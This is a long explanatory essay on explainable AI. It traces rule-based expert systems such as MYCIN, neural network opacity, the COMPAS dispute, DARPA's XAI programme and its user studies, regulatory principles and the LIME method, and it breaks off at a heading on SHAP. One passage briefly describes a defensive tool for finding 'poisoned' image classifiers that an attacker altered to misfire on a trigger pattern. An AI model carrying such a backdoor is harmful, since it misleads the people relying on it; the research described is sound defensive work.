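# Explainable AI and the move from readable rules to opaque neural networks in high-stakes decision support

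## How rule-based systems and neural networks reach a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to make a system's outputs understandable to the people who rely on them or are affected by them. The name became common after DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced an XAI programme in 2016, but researchers had been building programs that could explain their advice since the 1970s.

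Much of this work concerns decision support, which is software that gives a score, forecast or recommendation to the person or institution making a decision. Examples include a program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, a credit score, a forecast of reoffending that a judge reads before setting bail, and a flag that sends a welfare claim to an investigator. In each case, a person or office remains answerable for the decision and may have to give reasons for it. How well they can do so depends partly on the steps the software takes from its inputs to its output. People write down these steps in a rule-based system, but not in a neural network, where a training procedure adjusts numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit past cases.

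### MYCIN, a system of written rules

A rule-based system reaches conclusions by applying written if-then rules. If the rules come from specialists, it is usually called an expert system. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It used roughly 600 rules to infer which bacteria were causing a severe infection, such as meningitis, and to recommend antibiotics, often before the laboratory had identified the organism.

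*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives MYCIN's Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain) and is a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus Neisseria. MYCIN's programmers built every rule from 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template, so the program could automatically turn any of its rules into a readable sentence.

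MYCIN used backward chaining: it started with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked up the rules that could provide the answer. Any unknown condition in those rules became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that goal in turn. If no rule could help, the program prompted the doctor for the information.

Few medical rules hold without exception, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no information) to +1 (definitely true). Shortliffe thought that ordinary probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, did not suit the way doctors rule diagnoses out, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Meaning*. The 0.8 in Rule 009 is the strength of the conclusion when the conditions are certain. If the conditions have a certainty of only 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When two rules support the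 same conclusion, the second adds its own factor multiplied by the difference between the first factor and 1, so 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. A doctor could do these sums on paper, but Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the scheme's theoretical and practical limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and favoured a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

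The doctor could type WHY at any question. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already settled: the organism is gram-negative, it is a rod, and it can grow with or without oxygen. It then displays Rule 037, under which those facts, together with an infection caught outside hospital, point strongly (0.8) to a family of gut bacteria, the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that Rule 003 requires the category to identify the organism.

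The HOW command instead traces a finding back to its origin. For the finding about oxygen, the program cites Rule 027. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor answered. All these replies come from a record of goals and rules that the program keeps as it runs, so the doctor sees the steps that led to the conclusion.

MYCIN's advice was rated well on written cases. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists from outside Stanford rated ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, 57.5% for the treatment the patients had actually received, and 30% for a medical student.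 MYCIN also covered the treatable organism in every case, while two of the five faculty members each missed one.

Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty. Still, the study supports the claim that a system of several hundred written rules could perform about as well as specialists on a narrow problem. It also shows how much specialists disagree, since no prescriber satisfied the raters more than about two-thirds of the time.

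Hospitals never took MYCIN into routine use, largely because it ran as a stand-alone program on a big shared computer and doctors had to type in all the patient's information. Its builders wanted to know what would make such a system acceptable. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, at 1.42. Never making an error in treatment planning ranked thirteenth, at −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45.

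Those are the stated wishes of doctors around one university, more than half of whom had signed up for a course on medical computing. A questionnaire also cannot show that explanations would have changed how anybody treated a patient. Still, the ranking makes sense, because doctors who expect an adviser to be wrong now and then will want a way to tell when it is.

### What the replayed rules left out

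The MYCIN team soon learned that a reader could see a faithful replay of the rules and learn nothing from it. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to reuse the rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanation facility was surprisingly little use to students.

Clancey's standard example is an expert system's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The system can display the rule but does not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that as a newcomer he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct.

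Leaving out the reason for a rule makes it harder to know when to break it. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, observed that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. If a child has a life-threatening infection and the only drug available is one the rule forbids, a doctor can weigh stained teeth against the child's life only if they know that the rule exists to prevent staining.

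Some of MYCIN's reasoning was also implicit in the order of its rules and of the conditions within them. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. Its writers put age first because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but they did not state that assumption anywhere in the program. In other cases, the order had no medical basis. MYCIN considered bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis because it tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had typed them in. According to Clancey, even the certainty factors combined how probable a diagnosis was with how much it mattered to consider it when choosing treatment.

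William Swartout found the same gap in another program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors set doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the questions medical students and fellows asked when he had them use it. The program could answer questions about how it calculated a figure, but not about why a step was medically sensible, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. A doctor who typed "why?" when the program requested the patient's calcium level learned only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as one step towards beginning therapy. The programmer had known the medical reasons for that step, but nobody had put them in the program because it could run without them.

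Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisor. He gave it causal facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, and general principles, such as lowering a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN applied the principles to the facts, wrote the resulting dosing steps, and recorded how it derived them. When the advisor asked about potassium and a doctor typed "why?", the reply now gave the causal chain and the dose reduction it justified. This took more work at the start, because somebody had to write down the medical knowledge as well as the procedure. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the old advisor this way, but not all of it.

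### Why rules lost ground

Expert systems spread through business in the 1980s, but the term largely fell out of use in the 1990s. Rules survived in ordinary business software, where they mostly encode written policies. They worked much less well where people had not yet written down what they knew.

Extracting specialists' knowledge was slow because specialists are busy and much of what they know is not in the form of statements. Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, but the physicians very often could not, or gave tentative reasons after a long pause. Besides recording what experts said, Clancey recalled, the team spent much of 1975 to 1977 building and testing different versions of a single component, which let MYCIN reason about several samples taken from the same patient at different times.

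Large rule bases were also hard to change. Clancey reported in 1981 that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. Although each rule was readable, the collection as a whole was hard to understand because some rules existed mainly to control when others ran, and some depended on an undocumented order. This undermined the early hope that an expert could add or correct one rule without disturbing the rest.

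Writing rules from experts' explanations worked even less well for images and speech. A radiologist can point to a tumour on a scan but cannot define it in terms of the brightness of individual pixels, and a listener can recognise a word in many accents without being able to say which features of the sound identify it. A neural network can learn these tasks without such a definition, from a large number of examples labelled with the right answers. For many tasks, those examples became much easier to obtain than experts' time.

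### A neural network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes on the sum, commonly after replacing a negative sum with zero. The units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units, and a deep network has many layers of them. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a large set of past cases and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

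Take an imaginary benefits office that sends a claim for investigation when a network gives it a score of 50 or more. The network has three inputs, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no: *a*, the claimant reported income late; *b*, the claimant has two employers; *c*, the claimant is under 30. It has three hidden units and one output:

- h1 = a
- h2 = b
- h3 = max(0, a + b − 1)
- score = 10 + 20h1 + 10h2 + 30h3

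The expression max(0, …) stands for the larger of zero and the sum. With both *a* and *b* at 1, h3 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With only one of them the sum is 0, and with neither it is −1, which becomes 0. So h3 detects the combination. Age has a weight of zero throughout. That leaves four cases:

| Late income report (a) | Two employers (b) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
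| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | no |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | no |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | yes |

These four rows can completely replace the network. Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight kinds of claimant, but *c* makes no difference, so four rows cover them all. A caseworker can read the table and see that the extra 30 points for the combination are what to challenge. Without them, a claimant with both features would score 40 and the office would investigate nobody. The table doesn't show why the combination deserves 30 points, just as MYCIN didn't contain the reason for its tetracycline rule. A readable rule can also be a bad one, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

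Listing every combination of inputs in a table becomes impractical as networks grow. Thirty yes-or-no inputs would need more than a billion rows, and 300 would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Describing the network unit by unit is also impractical. A unit like h3 is either active or at zero, and for any fixed pattern of active units the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, which a person could in principle write out as a rule. But a million such units allow up to 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number about 300,000 digits long. Real networks use only a tiny fraction of these patterns, but that is still far too many for a person to read.

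The individual rules would not mean much either. The unit h3 stands for "both" because somebody designed it that way for an example. Training rewards accurate outputs, whether or not each unit matches a word that people use, so one learned unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single recognisable idea may be spread across hundreds of units. Image inputs are no easier to interpret, since a radiologist can read a condition on the brightness of pixel 4,017 but learns nothing from it.

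Swartout's solution also doesn't work for learned weights. He could recover the missing reasons because a programmer had once had them and could write them down. The training data and the fitting procedure determine a learned weight, so there is no programmer's reasoning behind it to recover.

### Opacity, explanation and faithfulness

An opaque model, or black box, is one where people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company or state may keep its model secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The model may be open to inspection, but most people lack the expertise to read code. Or the model may work at a scale and in a mathematical form that do not fit human reasoning, so that even its builders cannot follow it.

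The remedy depends on why the claimant can't see how the benefits office decides. If the office refuses to publish its four rows, a court can order it to. If it publishes them as program code, the claimant needs a translation into plain English, like the one MYCIN's templates gave doctors. If it replaces them with a million trained units, neither a court order nor a programming course will give the claimant anything like the table, and the office doesn't have such a table either. People arguing about black boxes often confuse these situations, and a vendor may claim that a model is too complex to explain when it is merely secret.

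An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and check, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Whether a model meets this definition depends on who is reading it. Looking back in 1993, Clancey argued that a "glass box" is a relation between a system's design and the practices of the people who use it, not a property of the system alone. For example, a specialist in infectious disease could easily understand MYCIN's tetracycline rule, but it puzzled Clancey.

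For an opaque model, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. MYCIN's replies to WHY, by contrast, came from the rules that had produced its advice. Swartout had already seen the risk of separating an explanation from the process it describes. Some programs of his day answered questions with English text that a programmer had stored beforehand. Anyone could change the code without changing the text, so nothing guaranteed that the program did what the text described.

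Such text may lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can fit every known output and still be unfaithful. Suppose that in one district every claimant under 30 has two employers and reported income late, and no older claimant has both characteristics. A procedure that compares the network's scores with the claim records might conclude that the network flags people for being under 30. That explanation correctly predicts every flag in the district, but it is false because age has no weight in the network. A 45-year-old from the next district with two employers and a late report would also score 70. Anyone can catch this mistake with a four-row table, but the people who need an explanation of a million-unit network cannot read the calculation they would have to check it against.

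## Why the trade-off returned and what explanation programmes promised

Few people outside research worried about unreadable neural networks before 2012, because few organisations used them for anything important. That changed after an image-recognition contest that year, and within six years opaque software had become a problem for hospitals, courts and legislators. Deep networks were only part of the reason. In the best-known dispute, over the COMPAS score used in American courts, the software was opaque because its owner kept it secret.

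### Deep learning moves from image contests to medicine

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with about 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, in the ImageNet challenge, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed. Many computer-vision researchers moved to deep learning soon afterwards. Matt Turek, who later managed DARPA's explainable-AI programme, recalled in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that AlexNet's result was a step change.

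Medical images were an obvious next use. In late 2016 researchers at Google reported a network that could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as ophthalmologists. A few weeks later a Stanford team reported that its network could identify skin cancer about as well as the 21 dermatologists it was compared with. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

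These results made the trade-off between accuracy and readability a serious one. MYCIN's builders gave up no accuracy by offering explanations, but a hospital that insisted on readable software for retinal scans might now miss disease that a network would have caught.

Some networks also found patterns that no specialist could name. In 2018 Google researchers reported a network that could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists did not know how to do. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it would correctly identify which was which about 97% of the time. The researchers had published how they built and trained the network, but even someone with all its weights would not have known which features of the photograph it relied on.

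### COMPAS and opacity by secrecy

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. It rates how likely a person is to offend again on a scale from 1 to 10, using their criminal record and a long questionnaire. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge cited the score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge the accuracy of a formula the company treated as a trade secret.

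The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, even though he could not see how the formula weighed them. But it barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence, and it required reports containing the score to include a warning to judges that its workings were secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

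By then COMPAS was also notorious for how its errors differed by race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally reliable for both groups, since about six in ten of the people rated as higher risk in each group went on to reoffend.

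Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A score flags 500 people in group A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 people in group B, of whom 120 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of those flagged reoffend. But the score wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who do not reoffend, or 40%, and only 80 of the 800 in group B, or 10%. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both kinds of error. Choosing which to equalise is a question of fairness, and explaining how the score works would not settle it.

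ProPublica also found the disparity without seeing the formula, using only the scores and a record of what happened to people afterwards. Outsiders can therefore test a secret model for some faults, but they could not tell Loomis whether the model had weighed his own record sensibly.

COMPAS appears to be much simpler than a deep network, judging by what its developer has disclosed. The developer's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few items, such as age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but leaves out the weights. A court could have made the score readable by ordering the developer to disclose them. Researchers later found that a short list of rules predicts reoffending about as well, which makes it hard to argue that accuracy required opacity. COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that courts face a trade-off between accurate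 models and readable ones, although people often cite it as an example.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was adopted in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It requires organisations that make certain important decisions about people by wholly automated means to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", whatever type of model they use. Lawyers soon disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Even so, companies that could not explain their opaque models now faced a legal risk as well as a technical problem.

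### What DARPA set out to build

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 for military reasons. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the lack of explanations partly to AI's success, because the learned models that replaced rule-based systems worked better but were harder to explain.

The call described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016), the programme's first manager, showed this to prospective applicants in a chart with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning was at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were at the opposite end, and other methods were in between.

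The chart became one of the most familiar images in the field, but Gunning labelled it "notional" and it did not plot any measurements. It also gave each method a single position, although a decision tree may lose much more accuracy on photographs than on loan applications. Three years later, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote a little more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability.

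Gunning's slides listed six questions that the user of an opaque system cannot answer. The first was "Why did you do that?" and the second was why the system had not done something else. The others were when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands covered only the first of these well. The questions about success and failure concern a system's behaviour over many cases, so even a perfect account of one decision may not help answer them. DARPA was least hopeful about correcting errors. The call described this as beyond most machine learning of the time, and the slides marked it "extra credit".

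The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, and Gunning had told applicants to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team each year. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Each team worked on one or both of two challenge areas:

- **Data analytics.** Software picks out items of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and an intelligence analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms.
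- **Autonomy.** Software controls a simulated vehicle or plays a strategy game, and an operator reviews what it did and decides which future missions to give it.

Neither area was medicine, credit, justice or welfare, although the programme's publicity often mentioned civilian uses and one team later worked with radiologists. The programme was intended to help the end user, the person who relies on a system's output. A suspect whom an analyst decides to pursue also has an interest in the reasons, but the programme did not set out to serve that person.

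DARPA proposed three strategies for making models more explainable. One of them, "deep explanation", meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or training them to generate explanations. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Another approach trained a second network to write a sentence justifying the first network's answer, for example by naming the markings that identify a woodpecker.

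"Interpretable models" meant learning models structured enough to be readable from the start, such as lists of if-then rules. The call invited these "even if their performance is less than optimal", so a loss of accuracy was assumed before anybody had measured it. "Model induction" meant treating the model as a black box, varying its inputs, recording its outputs, and fitting a simpler model to the results.

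Deep explanation attracted the most effort. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report (Gunning, 2017), listed six of the eleven teams under it. The programme as a whole aimed to give developers a range of methods to choose from and to move the whole curve on the chart towards models that were both accurate and explainable. A later DARPA programme, CLARA, returns to combining learned models with logical reasoning.

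Two of these strategies had the problem Swartout had seen in programs with stored explanations. A second network can write a convincing sentence about a woodpecker's markings even if the first network recognised the bird by the tree behind it. The call even suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

### How the programme measured an explanation

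DARPA insisted on testing explanations on people, which was unusual. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has described a review of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 126 (0.7%) validated their methods with human participants.

The evaluation framework had several measures, of increasing difficulty. Users rated whether an explanation was clear and useful. Researchers tested users' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system worked, for instance by asking them to predict what it would do next. They also measured whether the explanation helped people perform their task better, and whether it led to "appropriate trust", which means relying on the system when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. An explanation that only increases trust does badly on this last measure if the system is often wrong.

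Gunning and Aha set out four conditions for the experiments. People would use the explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, and a control group would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. The control group matters because redesigning a model to be explainable might make it worse, and a study that only switched explanations on and off would not detect that loss.

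Under the original plan, the government evaluator would define common test problems for all teams in the second phase. By 2019, developers were to choose the problems together with the evaluator instead. This let each team test what its system was good for, but made it harder to tell which kind of explanation worked best.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, according to Turek's July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked through an experiment alone, often on a crowdsourcing site. The total combines many experiments on different tasks, so it is not the sample size of a single trial.

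People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. This was the most favourable finding and also the least informative, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. Measures of preference and performance could change over time, so a single session might not predict how someone would use a system after months of practice.

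A collaboration between Rutgers University and GE Healthcare shows why the choice of measure matters. Its system explained a diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing the radiologist similar images from its training data, some with the condition and some without. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples may well have taught them how the algorithm behaves, which would help them judge when to doubt it. But being able to predict the algorithm's answer doesn't mean they know whether it is right, which is what matters for the patient.

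Explanations did more for people who were looking for faults in the software. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for examining "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has altered to give wrong answers whenever a particular pattern appears in an image. The tool let a person generate candidate patterns and test them. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone. A Berkeley team working on self-driving cars found that letting users also give the system advice in words raised trust significantly above the level achieved with explanations alone.

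The managers also revised their view of the trade-off in their 2021 retrospective. They said the programme had found evidence that explainability could improve performance, while acknowledging the usual belief that the two are in tension. Training a network to produce explanations gives it additional guidance, which may help it learn better features. They added that this might not hold in every case.

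One of their examples was Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley-led team for telling very similar categories apart. It takes a network's top guesses, finds the part of the image that supports each one, and compares it with the evidence the network used for that category in training. If the two do not match, it can change the answer. In Turek's figures, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

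Those gains are evidence against the idea that explanation methods always reduce accuracy. They provide little evidence about the original chart's claim that more readable models predict less well, because Guided Zoom is added to a deep network and the resulting model is still too opaque for anyone to read from start to finish.

### The Oregon State experiments

A team at Oregon State University ran a series of studies that show in more detail how people use explanations. Participants had to judge when they would let an AI agent play a strategy game for them. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how each disappointing result led to the next design.

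In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions about which part of a map to attack. One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice, and a third saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option. The fourth group saw both. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. When participants had to predict the agent's next move, their success varied widely from one decision to another in every group, and they showed no sign of improving with practice.

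The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent plan to describe. They built a new agent that looked ahead, predicting how the game would unfold after each possible move, so that its search could serve as the explanation. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw this agent's predictions made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw an agent that did not look ahead. The study was small, and it measured how people engaged with explanations without testing whether their conclusions were right.

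The participants also seemed to spend much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. The team therefore borrowed the after-action review, a debriefing procedure that the US Army developed in the 1970s. At each decision, the reviewer says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and records what to change.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. A coin toss decided who would follow the review steps. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game, saw the same explanation of two of its decisions, and looked for errors in its reasoning. The researchers had selected ten errors the agent made and exaggerated some that were too slight to notice. In one, the agent expected two new soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the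 only building that could make them produced one per round.

| Average per participant | Explanation only (32 people) | Explanation and review steps (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that matched one of the errors | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The review steps nearly tripled the share of errors people found. The paper's figure, that people were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular error, is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect look larger. According to Oregon State University, the improvement was enough for DARPA to extend the team's funding by a year.

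People who had a detailed explanation, a tutorial of at least half an hour and plenty of time, but no procedure to follow, found on average fewer than one of the ten errors. Those who also had a procedure still missed about three-quarters, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten. Both groups had the explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed. The results do suggest that a caseworker given an explanation but no time or method to check it will miss most errors.

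Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a kind of teaching. On that view, an organisation has to teach people to understand the system, because adding an explanation to a screen is not enough.

### What accountability was meant to gain

Supporters of explainable AI often wanted it to do more than improve users' performance. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) gave the examples of a doctor weighing a recommended treatment and a judge passing sentence with a forecast of reoffending. It argued that whoever takes responsibility for such a decision must be able to see all the steps behind it. DARPA had promised less. Its systems were to give a rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future, and a system can do all this without exposing every step.

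In the benefits office from the previous section, "accountability" covers several different needs. A caseworker checking one recommendation before opening an investigation needs to know that the late income report and the second employer produced the score of 70. An auditor looking for faults needs to see many cases, because the 30 extra points for the combination may look harmless in any single one. If the office has wrongly investigated thousands of people, a court will want to know who chose the training data, set the threshold at 50 and approved the system, and no explanation of the network's calculation will name those people. The claimant wants a reason they can understand and a way to get the decision changed if that reason is wrong.

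Two public bodies tried to turn these expectations into general principles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four in 2021, all of them about the system:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
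- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST's third principle requires an explanation to be faithful to how the system reached its decision, whether or not that decision is correct. This can conflict with the second principle, that explanations be meaningful to their audience, because a complete account of a large network would be accurate but meaningless to almost everybody. NIST recognised that different audiences need different explanations but did not say how much accuracy a simpler explanation may lose.

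The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had published joint guidance in 2020. It also has four principles, but they are for the organisation using the system: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's impact on the people affected and on wider society. The guidance starts with the person who receives the decision, whom DARPA's programme had mostly left out.

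That starting point changes what counts as an explanation. The guidance lists six kinds, and only the first, the "rationale" for a decision, is mainly about how the model reached its output. The others cover who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review, what data went into the decision, what the organisation did to make it fair, how it checked that the system is safe and accurate, and what effects the system may have. The benefits office could supply most of these from its own records for a network of any size, but it could not use them to tell a claimant why the network had given them a score of 70.

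Guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute advises organisations to prefer interpretable models where they can, and to use a black box only after considering the risks and with additional tools to help explain it. In preparing the guidance, the two bodies consulted citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester. For medical uses, such as diagnosing a stroke, the jurors tended to value accuracy above an explanation. They put more weight on explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where a person might want to dispute the decision or learn what to do differently.

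## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

Supporters of post-hoc explanation think an accurate model can be explained without changing it. They accept that nobody can read a network with a million units, but they want to keep it because it predicts well, and to study it by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. If they are right, the jurors who ranked accuracy above explanation in stroke diagnosis would not have to choose between the two.

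Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that for many tasks no readable model is accurate enough. Whether a sentence expresses approval, for example, depends on which of thousands of words it contains and how they combine, as in "not bad", and no short list of rules can cover that. On this view, an organisation that insists on a readable model has to accept more errors or give up the task.

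Supporters of after-the-fact explanation also saw practical advantages in a "model-agnostic" tool, which can explain any model because it only needs to run the model. An organisation can replace its model without retraining staff to read a new kind of explanation, and can compare the explanations of two very different models directly. The explanation can also refer to words or regions of an image, even if the model itself uses numbers that people can't interpret.

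One model can have several explanations, which matters because readers differ. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a free IBM toolkit of eight methods built on this idea. In its bank example, a loan officer checking a recommendation sees similar past applicants, and a refused applicant learns which few factors could change the decision. An executive gets a simpler model that approximates the whole system.

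Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be preferable if it predicts equally well. Their case therefore holds only when the black box is more accurate and an approximate explanation is good enough for the person who receives it.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

The same three researchers introduced the best-known model-agnostic tool, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a share of the credit for an output. LIME doesn't try to describe the whole model. It describes how the model behaves near a single case, in four steps:

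1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.

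The weights in the final sum are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. For one of Google's image networks it took about ten minutes.

LIME explains a text prediction as a weighted sum of individual words, so it cannot show that words matter only in combination. When a neural network rated "This is not bad" as positive because "not" and "bad" appeared together, LIME split the credit and gave each word a positive weight.

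The benefits network raises the same difficulty. A claimant who has two employers, reported income late and is under 30 has *a*, *b* and *c* all equal to 1 and a score of 70. The score is 30 with only *a* on, 20 with only *b*, and 10 with neither. If the four combinations of *a* and *b* are weighted equally, the best-fitting sum of separate effects is 2.5 + 35a + 25b, with no term for age. It gives this claimant 62.5 instead of 70 because separate effects cannot reproduce the extra 30 points for having both *a* and *b*.

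Weighting by closeness, with the weight halving for each altered input, changes the best fit to roughly −3.3 + 40a + 30b, which predicts 66.7. The network doesn't determine how quickly the weight should fall, so whoever sets σ partly determines the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may not be able to represent the model faithfully if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the result to the user. The choice of what to alter also limits what LIME can find. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that colour is the reason.

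### Shapley values and SHAP

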